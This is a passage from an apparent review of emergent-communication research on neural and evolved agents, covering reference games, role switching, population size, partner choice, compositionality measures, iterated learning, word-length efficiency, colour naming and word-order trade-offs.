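In their reference game, two agents drawn at random from a population both see all the objects. The speaker says one symbol and the listener points to an object. If the listener points to the wrong one, it finds out which was right. The two agents then learn from the game separately.

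Each agent has two small networks that it uses in both roles. One turns an object's measurements into a list of 64 numbers, and the other turns each symbol in the vocabulary into another list of 64. The similarity between an object and a symbol is the dot product of their lists (the sum of the products of entries in the same position) divided by 8, the square root of 64.

A speaker prefers the symbol that best singles out the topic t, as Botoko Ekila and colleagues' agents did. It gives each symbol w a discrimination score:

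δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − log Σⱼ exp(sim(j, w)),

where j runs over the other objects. The second term is a smooth substitute for the highest similarity among them. Suppose the topic is a ball, the only other object is a box, and the speaker's similarities are these:

| | bado | kiru |
|---|---|---|
| **ball** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **box** | 1.9 | 0 |
| **discrimination score** | 0.1 | 1.0 |

"Bado" fits the ball better than "kiru" does, but it fits the box almost as well. The speaker divides the scores by a temperature of 0.1 and applies a softmax, so it says "kiru" more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A listener with the same similarities applies a softmax to the column for "kiru", gives the ball a probability of 73 per cent, and points to it. It would have given the ball about 52 per cent after "bado".

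The speaker learns by REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a baseline, so it doesn't change after a failure. Toquebiau and colleagues intended this bias, which treats the speaker's word as valid and leaves the listener to adapt to it. After a success, the loss is −log π(w), where π(w) is the probability with which the speaker chose its word. If the speaker chose "kiru", which had a probability of 0.6, over "bado", which had 0.4, the update raises the score of "kiru" and lowers that of "bado" by the same amount. The score of a competing word that the speaker was very unlikely to say hardly changes. The softmax therefore produces lateral inhibition without a separate rule.

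The listener's loss has two parts:

L = −log p(t | w) − 0.2 log π(w | t).

Reducing the first part, the prediction loss, makes the listener more likely to point to the topic when it hears w. Reducing the second, the imitation loss, makes it more likely to say w itself if it has to name that topic in that scene. The agents exchange only the symbol and the outcome, so learning is decentralised.

In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) had already let neural agents change roles within groups. But their agents first learn a ready-made artificial language from examples and then adapt it by talking, whereas Toquebiau's agents start with random weights.

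### Changing roles against fixed roles

Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten agents for two million games and compared them with populations of five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners. On average, an agent played the same number of games in both. The table shows the results on new scenes, averaged over ten runs:

| Pictures | Objects per scene | Success, changing roles (%) | Coherence, changing roles (%) | Success, fixed roles (%) | Coherence, fixed roles (%) |
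|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of colour | 3 | 99.13 | 93.18 | 97.36 | 5.84 |
| Objects in photographs | 2 | 99.61 | 94.11 | 97.91 | 1.55 |
| Celebrity faces | 10 | 97.41 | 82.74 | 88.54 | 13.83 |
| Everyday scenes | 10 | 96.53 | 81.91 | 82.55 | 10.05 |

On photographed objects, the permanent speakers nearly always succeeded but used the same word as each other less than 2 per cent of the time, apparently because each had its own vocabulary. In populations with changing roles, about four symbols made up 95 per cent of everything the agents said. With fixed roles the figure was about 20, as would be expected if five speakers each had four words of their own.

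Permanent speakers don't converge on a shared language with more training. On the faces, the fixed-role population needed about 20 million games to reach 95 per cent success, forty times as many as the population with changing roles. At that point its coherence was 16 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the population with changing roles.

The comparison in the first table is slightly unfair, because permanent listeners never speak and so had no imitation loss. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore also trained them with one, and varied its weight on the faces:

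| Weight of imitation | Success, changing roles (%) | Coherence, changing roles (%) | Success, fixed roles (%) | Coherence, fixed roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63 | 68.42 | 88.54 | 13.83 |
| 0.2 | 97.41 | 82.74 | 86.14 | 18.94 |
| 1 | 89.25 | 87.30 | 76.62 | 33.83 |

Most of the difference already appears in the row without imitation. When an agent learns as a listener that "bado" goes with the ball, it raises a similarity that it also uses when speaking, much as an agent does with the single table of bidirectional Q-learning. Imitation strengthens this effect but somewhat reduces success. Changing roles and sharing one network both contribute, and none of the experiments separates their effects. Testing agents that take turns but keep separate networks for speaking and listening would show how much turn-taking contributes by itself.

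The discrimination score was also essential in crowded scenes. When speakers chose words only by similarity to the topic, success fell to 38.07 per cent on the faces and to 9.73 per cent on the everyday scenes, where guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Adding imitation made these speakers worse, because they all ended up using a single symbol for every topic.

### How many words, and what they stand for

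The vocabulary had 100 symbols in all the main experiments. Toquebiau and colleagues also varied its size from 2 to 500 in the experiment with faces. With two symbols, agents succeeded 19.84 per cent of the time, close to the limit of 20 per cent, because a listener who hears only two different words can pick out at most two of the ten faces in a scene. With ten symbols, they succeeded 76.09 per cent of the time. With 35 or more, success was above 96 per cent, and the agents always settled on 31 to 35 symbols for nearly all their messages, even when 500 were available.

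Permanent speakers responded differently to spare symbols. Their coherence fell from 80.51 per cent with ten symbols to 6.14 per cent with 500. The small vocabulary had made them share words, because two speakers choosing from the same ten symbols can hardly avoid overlap. A researcher who used a small vocabulary could therefore mistake this overlap for a convention the agents had reached by talking to one another.

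The list of symbols in this model is fixed, so all invention happens before the first game, when the program gives each agent random weights and therefore a random initial interpretation of every symbol.

To find out what the symbols meant, Toquebiau and colleagues recorded 100,000 games about new faces. People had labelled each picture for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, but the agents never saw these labels. For each symbol, the researchers calculated how much more often the topic had each attribute than the other faces in the scene. Symbol 71 went with smiling, youth and blond hair, among other attributes. Symbol 93 went with men, grey hair and age, and agents used it to pick out an older man among younger faces. Symbol 57 went with young men with light facial hair.

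The symbols thus stood for bundles of attributes that tend to occur together, and none meant just "smiling". The agents did not need a symbol for a single attribute, since any mixture that separates one face from nine others earns the reward. This method has the same weakness as the program that paired "sink" with toothbrushes. If symbol 71 depended on lighting or a turn of the head common in pictures of smiling young people, the labels could not be used to detect it.

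### Ten agents or a thousand

People's languages seem to vary with the size of the community. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) cites comparisons across the world's languages in which larger communities tend to have more systematic languages. It also cites an experiment in which larger groups invented more compositional languages.

Neural agents did not at first show the same benefit. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent communication at scale*, tested populations of up to 100 agents and found that adding agents did not by itself produce robust codes that carried over well to new inputs. They then tried other ways of using a population, through voting and imitation. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, pointed to the agents' similarity as an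 explanation. Leung and colleagues report that, in that paper's reconstruction games, agents that learned at different speeds developed a more stable and structured language.

Both studies kept speakers and listeners apart, so neither population had the pressure that comes from changing roles. Toquebiau and colleagues tested that pressure at three sizes on the photographed objects, giving each agent about 100,000 games:

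| Agents | Games in total | Success (%) | Coherence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 98.97 | 91.23 |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.40 | 91.62 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.89 | 92.01 |

Two agents drawn at random from the largest population would use the same word 92 per cent of the time. Larger populations took longer to reach this level because a useful word had to spread to more agents. In the minimal naming game, a population a hundred times larger needs about ten times as many games per agent. Here, the same number of games per agent was nearly enough for the larger populations too. But the task was the easiest of the four, with two objects per scene and a language of about four words, and 100,000 games per agent may have been generous.

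These experiments can't settle whether larger populations of neural agents invent more compositional languages, as larger groups of people do, because each message is a single symbol with no parts to combine.

### Changing partners

Neural networks usually learn from batches. Two agents might play 500 games about different scenes before each makes one update based on the average. Batches make updates more stable, and earlier experiments used batches of 32 to 1,024 games. Toquebiau and colleagues compared batches with learning after every game, in populations of 100 agents that played ten million games about faces. Even with the best learning rate for each batch size, success and coherence both fell as the batches grew.

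Batching makes agents update less often and change partners less often. An agent in these populations plays about 200,000 games, so with batches of 500 it makes only about 400 updates. It also plays each batch with a single partner, so it has only about 400 meetings, or about four with each of the other agents. To separate the two effects, Toquebiau and colleagues had agents keep the same partner for a whole batch but learn after each game. These agents did better than batched ones at sizes below 500, but their success still fell as the stretches with one partner grew longer. Rare updates and long stays with one partner are therefore both harmful. A pair left alone for long can drift towards a private code, which the next partner then has to undo.

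In Leung and colleagues' naming game, agents choose their own partners. Besides its Q-table of words, each of the 100 agents keeps a value for every other agent, which estimates the reward for playing with it. When it is an agent's turn, it picks agent i with a probability proportional to

exp(−15 Qᵢ).

The minus sign makes the agent prefer partners with whom it has failed, which Leung and colleagues call curiosity. The agent moves its chosen partner's value 5 per cent of the way towards the latest reward, which is 1 or −1. If all values start at 0, a single failure lowers a partner's value to −0.05 and makes that partner about twice as likely as any other to be chosen next. After ten failures in a row, the value is −0.40 and the agent picks that partner about 81 per cent of the time.

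Nearly all games fail at first, so each agent soon settles on one partner and keeps playing with it until they begin to understand each other. The partner's value then rises, and the agent switches to another. Several agents often choose the same partner, so the network of choices looks like a tree early on, and local conventions form around popular agents. Once all agents understand one another fairly well, the values are nearly equal and agents choose partners almost at random, which keeps local dialects from becoming fixed.

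The table compares this rule with random partners. It counts the agents whose words for all 100 concepts match the most common lexicon, so a single different word excludes an agent.

| Who can meet | Rounds to 95% agreement, random | Rounds to 95% agreement, curious | Agreement after 300,000 rounds, random (%) | Agreement after 300,000 rounds, curious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 255,300 | 209,800 | 96.94 | 99.09 |
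| 20 random contacts each | not reached | 255,000 | 75.15 | 96.11 |
| A few agents with very many contacts | not reached | 277,700 | 73.69 | 95.89 |
| Mostly neighbours on a ring, with some distant contacts | not reached | not reached | 1.52 | 78.88 |

When everyone can meet, agents that choose partners out of curiosity need about 18 per cent fewer rounds to reach a shared lexicon than agents that choose at random. Curiosity matters much more on a ring-shaped small-world network, where neighbours are mostly connected to one another's neighbours and separate conventions can survive side by side. After 500,000 rounds there, 89.06 per cent of curious agents shared a lexicon, compared with 4.34 per cent of agents with random partners.

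Staying with one partner helps Leung's agents but hurts Toquebiau's, probably in large part because the rules for changing partners differ. Leung's curious agents leave a partner once they understand it, whereas Toquebiau's agents, when batches are long, keep playing with a partner they have understood for hundreds of games. When Leung and colleagues reversed the preference so that agents favored partners they already understood, agreement across the population got worse. They expect this reversed preference to produce many separate languages.

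Danovski and Brede (2022) observed a related effect in *On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations*. Their agents could reconnect towards better communicators, and the population developed a core of well-connected agents and a periphery of excluded ones. The study also found that small-world connections speed up agreement, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. The two results are compatible if they rest on different comparisons. A few distant contacts help a population that otherwise talks only to its neighbours, but agreement is still harder in a ring with such contacts than in a network where all contacts are random.

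Choosing partners this way needs no central program, since each agent relies on its own record. But the agents must recognise one another and remember how past games went, which the ordinary naming game doesn't require.

### What a newcomer has to learn

The benefit of agreeing on words is easier to see when a new agent arrives than in an established population. Among established agents on the faces, those without imitation had a slightly higher success rate than those with it, although their coherence was 14 points lower.

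Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents to name patches of colour, varying the weight given to imitation and stopping each time at 95 per cent success. They then added one untrained agent that only listened, and counted the games it needed to reach the same success rate. Newcomers needed about 10,000 games on average in populations trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with an imitation weight of 1, where coherence was highest. Each setting had 30 runs.

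A newcomer to a population with a common language has fewer words to learn and hears each one used in the same way more often. In the earlier runs with ten agents on the same colours, about nine symbols made up 95 per cent of messages with imitation, compared with about 20 without it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the smaller vocabulary and the more consistent use, because imitation changes both. It also tests only understanding. A newcomer that had to speak would probably benefit more, because in a population full of synonyms it has to learn which words to use as well as what they mean.

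In *Population-level linguistic conventionality benefits the robustness, learnability, and cognitive efficiency of emergent languages*, Wright, Verheyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a shared language is more robust, easier for newcomers to learn, and less demanding for the agents who use it. The newcomer test supports the claim about learning. The vocabulary counts fit the claim about demands on agents, because an agent that must understand five private codes has to store several words for the same thing.

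These advantages matter most in a population whose members change. If an agent that always acts as speaker has a private code and is replaced, every listener has to learn the new speaker's words, whereas with a common language only the newcomer has to learn. A common language can outlast all the agents that created it, as long as newcomers learn it faster than experienced speakers leave.

### When the code itself has to change

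A population that has agreed on a code may later need another. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, modelled such a change in colonies of bee-like agents whose code is based on the waggle dance. A honeybee that has found food dances in a figure of eight, and the straight part indicates the food's direction. Some species dance on horizontal combs and point straight at the food. Others dance on vertical combs and can't do this, so they use gravity as a reference. Straight up stands for the direction of the sun, so a dance 40 degrees to the right of vertical means food 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

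Chrupała's agents evolve over generations and don't learn from reward during their lives. The workers of a colony share a set of inherited traits, with small individual differences. One trait sets how precisely a dancer points, another how often a worker follows a dance instead of searching at random, and others how readily it dances and how far it flies. A colony gains from the food it collects and loses a little for flying, dancing and attending to dances. Colonies that do well leave more offspring colonies, whose traits mutate slightly. The dance indicates the direction of a food site, but not its distance or quality.

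In the first experiment, 60 colonies with horizontal combs evolved for 60 generations. Their dances were vague at first, and workers had little tendency to follow them. Precise pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find. If sites were very small or scarce, too few workers found food to start any dancing, and if large sites were everywhere, searching at random worked as well as following a dance. The dance was most useful when there were a few large sites.

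The second experiment added a trait for the tilt of the comb and separate traits for how much weight dancers and followers give to gravity over direct pointing. Chrupała also assumed that a vertical comb has other advantages that raise the colony's food income by a fixed proportion. Dancers and followers now face the same difficulty as reinforcement learners that learn at the same time, because a dancer that switches to the new code alone misleads its followers.

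The change can happen gradually because both codes work on a sloping comb. At 45 degrees, direct pointing keeps at least 71 per cent of its strength in every direction, and the gravity reference has 71 per cent of its full strength. The agents can blend the two codes and shift the balance in small steps. Chrupała notes that this assumption of blending makes the change easier, and that agents who had to use one code or the other would misunderstand each other more during the change.

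The most favourable conditions that a computer search found included large mutations and a vertical comb that raised income by more than half. Under these conditions, the change succeeded in 95 of 100 new runs if followers ignored the slope of the comb when reading a dance, and in 90 if they corrected for it. After 120 generations, these populations had mostly vertical combs, and both dancers and followers gave gravity at least half the weight. With smaller benefits, the change usually still happened in some runs, but often in only a minority. It was also more likely when mutations in dancers and followers tended to go in the same direction, especially when mutations were small. This coupling has part of the effect that a single network has in Toquebiau's agents, because a change on one side of the code carries over to the other.

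Chrupała reports that the best settings produced no breakdown of communication, but counts a run as a breakdown only if the share of successful foraging flights fell to 2 per cent or less in some generation. Chrupała presents the result as evidence that such a change is possible, without claiming that it was likely or that bees went through it. Biologists disagree about the starting point, since a recent reconstruction suggests that the common ancestor of honeybees already danced on vertical combs.

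## How far invented languages resemble human language

In human languages, the meaning of a message comes from the meanings of its parts, a property called compositionality. Someone who has never seen a purple tractor can still describe one and be understood, because "purple" and "tractor" mean the same in that phrase as elsewhere. Compositionality lets people with a limited vocabulary talk about an unlimited number of things. Human languages have other regularities too. Frequent words tend to be short, many languages divide up colours in similar ways, and languages with free word order have more use for markers that show who did what to whom. Researchers have looked for all of these in the languages of artificial agents.

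### Scoring a code for four objects

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, illustrate the usual test of compositionality with four objects and messages of two letters, each of them a or b:

| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba |
| red box | ba | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab |
| red circle | bb | bb |

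In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the holistic code, the messages for the two boxes are swapped. Every object still has its own message, so two agents could use either code without failing.

The usual score, topographic similarity, measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, the researcher counts how many attributes differ and how many edits turn one message into the other. The score is the correlation between the two counts:

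| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, compositional | Edits, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The compositional code scores 1, because its column matches the attribute column exactly. For the holistic code, each column has an average of 4/3. The products of the deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5. (Ren and colleagues' own table gives 0.5, apparently without the minus sign.)

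Suppose agents must name four objects, which come in two colours and two shapes, using two-letter messages from a two-letter alphabet. There are 256 ways to assign the four possible messages to the objects. Only 24 give each object its own message, and only eight of those are compositional, with one letter standing for colour and the other for shape. The compositional share shrinks quickly as the number of colours and shapes grows. With eight colours, eight shapes and eight letters, about 10⁸⁹ codes give each of the 64 objects its own message, and only about three billion of them are compositional. Agents that picked a working code at random would almost never pick a compositional one.

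Topographic similarity is a crude measure. The holistic code scores worse on it than an unrelated pair of lists would on average, even though the code's second letter reliably gives the shape. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) therefore added a measure called positional disentanglement in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. For each position in the message, it takes the information that the symbol gives about the attribute it best predicts, subtracts the information about the second-best attribute, and divides by the symbol's entropy (the number of bits needed to say which symbol occurs there). The score is the average over positions. The compositional code gets 1 and the holistic code gets 0.5, since its second letter is perfect and its first letter, taken alone, gives no information.

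### Compositional codes under restriction

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested how readily neural agents develop a language resembling human language. In its game, an answerer sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible objects. A questioner cannot see the object but knows which two attributes it has to report. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses the values of those attributes. Both agents learn by REINFORCE from the same reward.

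Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the remaining 13 or so. The table shows how often the questioner got both attributes right:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Training objects (%) | New objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100 | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100 | 74.4 |

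When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used the two symbols it sent as an identifier for the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 stood for a filled red triangle. The agents shared no identifiers for new objects, so the code failed on most of them.

The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for a compositional code with one question for each attribute and one answer for each value. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it wanted, and its second symbol had no consistent meaning. The answerer then had only 16 combinations of values to tell apart, and it gave each one its own pair of symbols.

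Limiting the answerer to four symbols would not have ruled this out, because two rounds of four symbols still allow 16 different answers. So Kottur and colleagues also erased the answerer's memory between rounds. It then couldn't tell the first round from the second and could respond only to the question it had just heard. The questioner now used one symbol to ask for the colour, another for the shape and a third for the style, and each answer had a fixed meaning for each question. For example, "1" meant blue after the colour question and a triangle after the shape question.

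The restricted agents did by far the best on new objects, but they still got a quarter of the cases wrong, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong answer to the right question. Kottur and colleagues concluded that success in the game does not by itself produce a compositional language, and that researchers have to steer agents towards one. The restrictions are also very unlike human conditions, since people who answer questions remember what they have just said.

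### New combinations without separate parts

Agents seem to need compositionality to talk about new combinations of attributes. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) argues for this with the example of a speaker who calls a solid purple square "1" and a solid purple circle "2". The listener can't tell from these labels that "2" has anything to do with purple.

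Chaabouni and colleagues used a reconstruction game to test whether agents communicate better about new objects when the set of objects is larger. The objects had two to four attributes with up to 100 values each, and a tenth of them were kept back for testing. With only 100 objects (two attributes with ten values each), agents got none of the new ones right. With 10,000 objects, they got nearly all of them right. The number of values per attribute also mattered. With the number of objects fixed at 10,000, success on new ones was 92.7 per cent when each attribute had 100 values, 66.7 per cent with 140 values and 22.8 per cent with 200. With 200 values, the agents saw each value of one attribute with far fewer values of the other, so they had less evidence that the two vary independently.

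Languages that worked for new objects were not reliably more compositional than those that failed. Chaabouni and colleagues compared success on new objects with three measures of compositionality in 141 settings and found a significant correlation in only four. In one setting, languages with more than 98 per cent success on new objects ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 on topographic similarity, one of the three measures.

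A code that works this way is easy to construct. Suppose there are five colours and five shapes, each numbered 0 to 4. The speaker sends colour + shape as its first symbol and colour + 2 × shape as its second. Sums that pass 4 start again from 0, as on a clock with five hours, so for colour 3 and shape 4 the speaker sends 2 and 1. The listener subtracts the first symbol from the second to get the shape, which is −1, or 4 on this clock, and then subtracts the shape from the first symbol to get the colour. The code covers every combination, including new ones, although neither symbol alone gives any information about the colour or the shape. Both agents must have learned the rule, but the rule need not give each symbol its own meaning.

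Chaabouni and colleagues found similar but less tidy codes among neural agents. In one, the third symbol mostly gave the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gave the second. When they shuffled the other two symbols between messages and kept only the third in place, the listener still got the first attribute right 89 per cent of the time. The first symbol meant almost nothing alone but settled cases that the other two left ambiguous. Another code succeeded on more than 99 per cent of new objects, though no single symbol let the listener recover either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time.

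Two works dispute the conclusions drawn from these results. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) responds to such results, including one in which researchers wrote the speaker's messages by hand and found that a listener sometimes did better with a non-compositional code. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, report a reanalysis by Conklin and Smith, who attribute the missing correlation to the measure. Topographic similarity penalises synonyms, so a perfectly regular language with two words for each colour scores badly. The positional measure has the same fault. If a position has two interchangeable symbols for each of four colours, its symbols carry 2 bits about colour but have an entropy of 3 bits, so it scores 0.67 instead of 1.

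The objection weakens the statistics, and many of the low-scoring languages may have been more regular than they looked. But it does not explain the code in which no symbol meant anything on its own, since synonyms would not stop a listener from understanding a symbol.

Chaabouni and colleagues found an advantage for compositional codes when they froze each speaker and trained a new listener on its messages. The more compositional the language was, the faster the listener learned it (a correlation of up to 0.87) and the better it did on new objects (up to 0.81). The relationship held, though more weakly, when the new listener was a smaller network or had a different design. They suggest that a compositional code might first arise by chance and then spread because newcomers learn it easily.

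### Passing a language through generations

Research on this idea in people goes back further. Simon Kirby, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, developed iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output and then produces the data for the next. When people passed on small artificial languages this way in experiments, the languages became easier to learn over the generations, which researchers attribute to growing compositionality.

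*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* explains the result by two opposing pressures. Learners have limited time and memory, which favours simple languages. That pressure alone would lead to one word for everything. Speakers also need to tell things apart, which alone would allow a separate, unrelated word for each thing. A compositional language satisfies both pressures because it is quick to learn and still distinguishes every meaning.

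Suppose a language has a message for each of 64 objects (eight colours and eight shapes), and a child hears only 32 of the messages. If the messages are unrelated, the child has to make up the other 32, and the old ones disappear. If each message has one symbol for the colour and one for the shape, the child hears each colour and each shape about four times and can work out the missing messages. Regular parts of a language therefore survive this bottleneck, while irregular parts keep changing until they happen to become regular.

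Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested how replacing the listener affects the languages that neural agents invent. One speaker described 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) in messages of two symbols. In half the runs, a new, untrained listener took over after every 6,000 training steps, for 50 listeners in all. The resulting languages had an average topographic similarity of 0.59, against 0.51 for speakers that kept the same listener, and new listeners learned them faster. One of the best languages scored 0.97. Its messages for black objects began with b, those for blue objects began with h, and those for squares ended in g. The only exception to its patterns was the yellow circle, which was "ga" instead of "gc".

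An average gain of 0.08 still leaves most of these languages far from compositional. The cause seems to differ from Kirby's, because Li and Bowling's speaker never learns from a predecessor and so its language never passes through a bottleneck. Their training gives the speaker a small bonus for varying its messages. When a new listener arrives, success falls to about 20 per cent, the level of guessing among five objects, so the speaker loses little reward by trying new messages. It may then settle on a code that the newcomer learns more easily. This explanation fits two other results. When the speaker had ten listeners and Li and Bowling replaced them one at a time, success dropped only slightly at each change, and the score stayed around 0.56. When they halved the bonus, the advantage did not appear.

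Ren and colleagues came closer to Kirby's design by replacing both agents in every generation. Each generation has three phases:

1. A new speaker learns from messages that the previous speaker produced, and a new listener learns from the new speaker.
2. The two play a reference game together, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
3. The speaker names the objects, and its messages become the lessons for the next speaker.

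The first phase, in which speakers learn from their predecessors, has to be long enough to pass on the language but short enough to leave out some of its irregularities. Ren and colleagues found that a speaker learning an irregular language at first produces messages more regular than those it is taught, and reproduces the irregularities only later. A speaker that stops early therefore passes on a more regular language than it received. After 80 generations, topographic similarity was 0.20 when speakers had 100 rounds of lessons, because they learned almost nothing from their predecessors. It was 0.94 with 2,000 rounds and 0.84 with 8,000.

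They also kept some of the 64 objects out of training. The table shows how often agents succeeded with these new objects, depending on which agents the researchers replaced:

| Objects kept back | Neither (%) | Listener only (%) | Speaker only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 59.8 | 84.7 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 75.5 |
| 32 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 55.8 |

Across many runs, Ren found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success with new objects. Ren's world had only 64 objects, which helps explain the difference from Chaabouni and colleagues' result. In a world of about that size, Chaabouni's ordinary agents could not handle new objects at all, so a regular code could help. In large worlds, agents learned general rules of some kind without one. Lesson length also varied between Ren's runs and affected both quantities, which would raise the correlation.

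Passing a language through generations of agents does not always make it compositional. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), highly compositional languages gradually became dominant when the agents received numbers as a fixed list of features or as an image, but not when they received the same information in a format called a "bag". The input format therefore also affects which languages are easy to learn.

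### Frequent meanings and long words

In English, common words such as "the" and "of" are short, and rare words are often long. George Zipf attributed this tendency, known as Zipf's law of abbreviation, to least effort, since people say common words often and shortening them saves the most work. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) reports that the pattern holds in every language for which anyone has tested it.

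Human languages tend to use shorter words for more frequent meanings, but *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) found the opposite in neural agents. The most frequent inputs got the longest messages, and messages in general approached the maximum length. If one meaning comes up 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the available messages have one symbol and 30 symbols, giving the shorter message to the more frequent meaning produces an average length of 3.9 symbols, while the reverse produces 27.1.

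The agents had no reason to avoid long messages for frequent inputs. A neural speaker does not get tired, and the game did not reward brevity. Long messages also help the listener because they can differ from each other in more places. An alphabet of 40 symbols gives only 40 one-symbol messages, but 1,600 two-symbol messages and 64,000 three-symbol messages. Frequent inputs contribute most to the reward, so the agents gained most by making the messages for those inputs easy to recognise.

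When the researchers added a penalty for long messages, the languages began to follow Zipf's law. Galke and Raviv describe a second remedy, by Rita and colleagues in 2020, which made the speaker "lazy" by penalising length and the listener "impatient" by having it guess the meaning as early as possible while reading. An impatient listener gives the speaker a reason to put the useful symbols first, and the penalty then removes the rest, which are no longer needed.

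### Colour names

Colour allows a more direct comparison with people. The World Color Survey had about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour chips. Languages differ greatly in how many basic colour words they have. A smaller vocabulary is easier to learn, but each word covers more colours and so tells the listener less. If three words each cover 110 chips, a listener who treats all chips with the same name alike needs another log₂ 110 ≈ 6.8 bits to identify the exact chip. With eleven words that each cover 30 chips, the listener needs another 4.9 bits. Earlier research found that human languages come close to the best accuracy possible for their number of words.

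In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues had two neural agents play a game about the same 330 colour chips. The speaker saw a chip, distorted by noise, and sent one of up to 50 words. The listener then picked a chip, and the reward was larger the closer that chip was to the right one. The agents used fewer words when the noise was stronger, which makes sense because fine distinctions help less when the colours keep shifting. Varying the noise produced languages with three to eleven words.

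For any given number of words, the agents' languages were about as informative as human languages. They also grouped similar colours together nearly as well as possible. The agents got no reward for using few words, so the trade-off between number of words and informativeness came from the noise and the game.

The categories themselves matched human ones only weakly. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two languages divide the chips identically and around 0 when they agree only by chance:

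| Colour words | Human languages with each other | Agents' languages with each other | Human with agents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The figures for three and eleven words are based on very few human languages. The clearest mismatch was that the agents' languages did not separate light from dark, whereas human languages with few colour words do. The agents' colour words also did not appear in the order that linguists have proposed for human languages, although new words tended to split an existing category, as they do in human languages.

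Many different divisions of the colours are almost equally efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which categories a language will have. The resemblance that did appear is partly due to the reward, which used a model of human colour vision to measure how similar two colours are. Kågebäck and colleagues think the remaining difference comes from features of human eyes and surroundings that their agents lack.

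### Word order and case

"The fox chased the crow" and "the crow chased the fox" differ in meaning only because of word order. In a language with free word order, a listener needs some other clue, such as a case marker that identifies the one being chased. People who learn artificial languages in the laboratory tend to trade word order off against case marking, keeping the marker where the order is unreliable.

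*NeLLCom-X* reproduced this trade-off in agents that first learned a ready-made language and then talked to each other. Each sentence describes one of eight actions between two of ten characters and puts the verb last, as in "Tom Jerry chase". In the starting language, the subject comes before the object half the time, and half the sentences have a marker after the object. An ideal listener would have to guess who is chasing whom in the unmarked sentences, and so would understand only 75 per cent of all sentences.

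After talking to each other, agents often moved towards a fixed word order and dropped the marker, or kept the order free and used the marker more. In groups of two, the correlation between free order and marker use was only 0.32, and many pairs ended up with both a fixed order and a marker. In groups of 20 it was 0.73, though that figure comes from only ten groups. Pairs did no better with much longer training. In a larger group, an agent hears many partners, so a marker is worth dropping only if the whole group keeps to one order.

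Each agent had separate networks for speaking and listening that shared only their representations of words and meanings. This sharing alone did not prevent one-way codes like the foraging pair's, so the agents also had to occasionally listen to their own sentences.

The agents did not invent word order or the marker. The experiment shows how speakers choose between grammatical devices that a language already has, but not where those devices come from. *NeLLCom-X* notes that such tiny languages may allow only proof-of-concept conclusions.

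### From simulated agents to the first languages

Researchers use simulations because nobody has access to the communication systems that came between those of other animals and modern languages, and laboratory experiments with people cannot cover large populations or long stretches of time (Rita, Michel and colleagues, *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, 2024). *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the evidence as two data points, animal communication before language and the languages people speak now. It is still unknown whether the change from one to the other was gradual or sudden.

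In *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), Galke, Ram and Raviv objected that the standard experiments leave out conditions that shape human languages. Most used a single pair of agents, and agents took turns as speaker and listener in only one of the experiments they listed, although human participants in comparable studies usually do. The experiments also leave out limits on memory. A person in a large group can't remember a separate set of words for each acquaintance, which pushes the group towards a regular language, but a neural network usually has room to memorise every partner's habits. They proposed limiting agents' capacity so that they couldn't store a separate message for every meaning from every partner and would have to reuse parts of messages.

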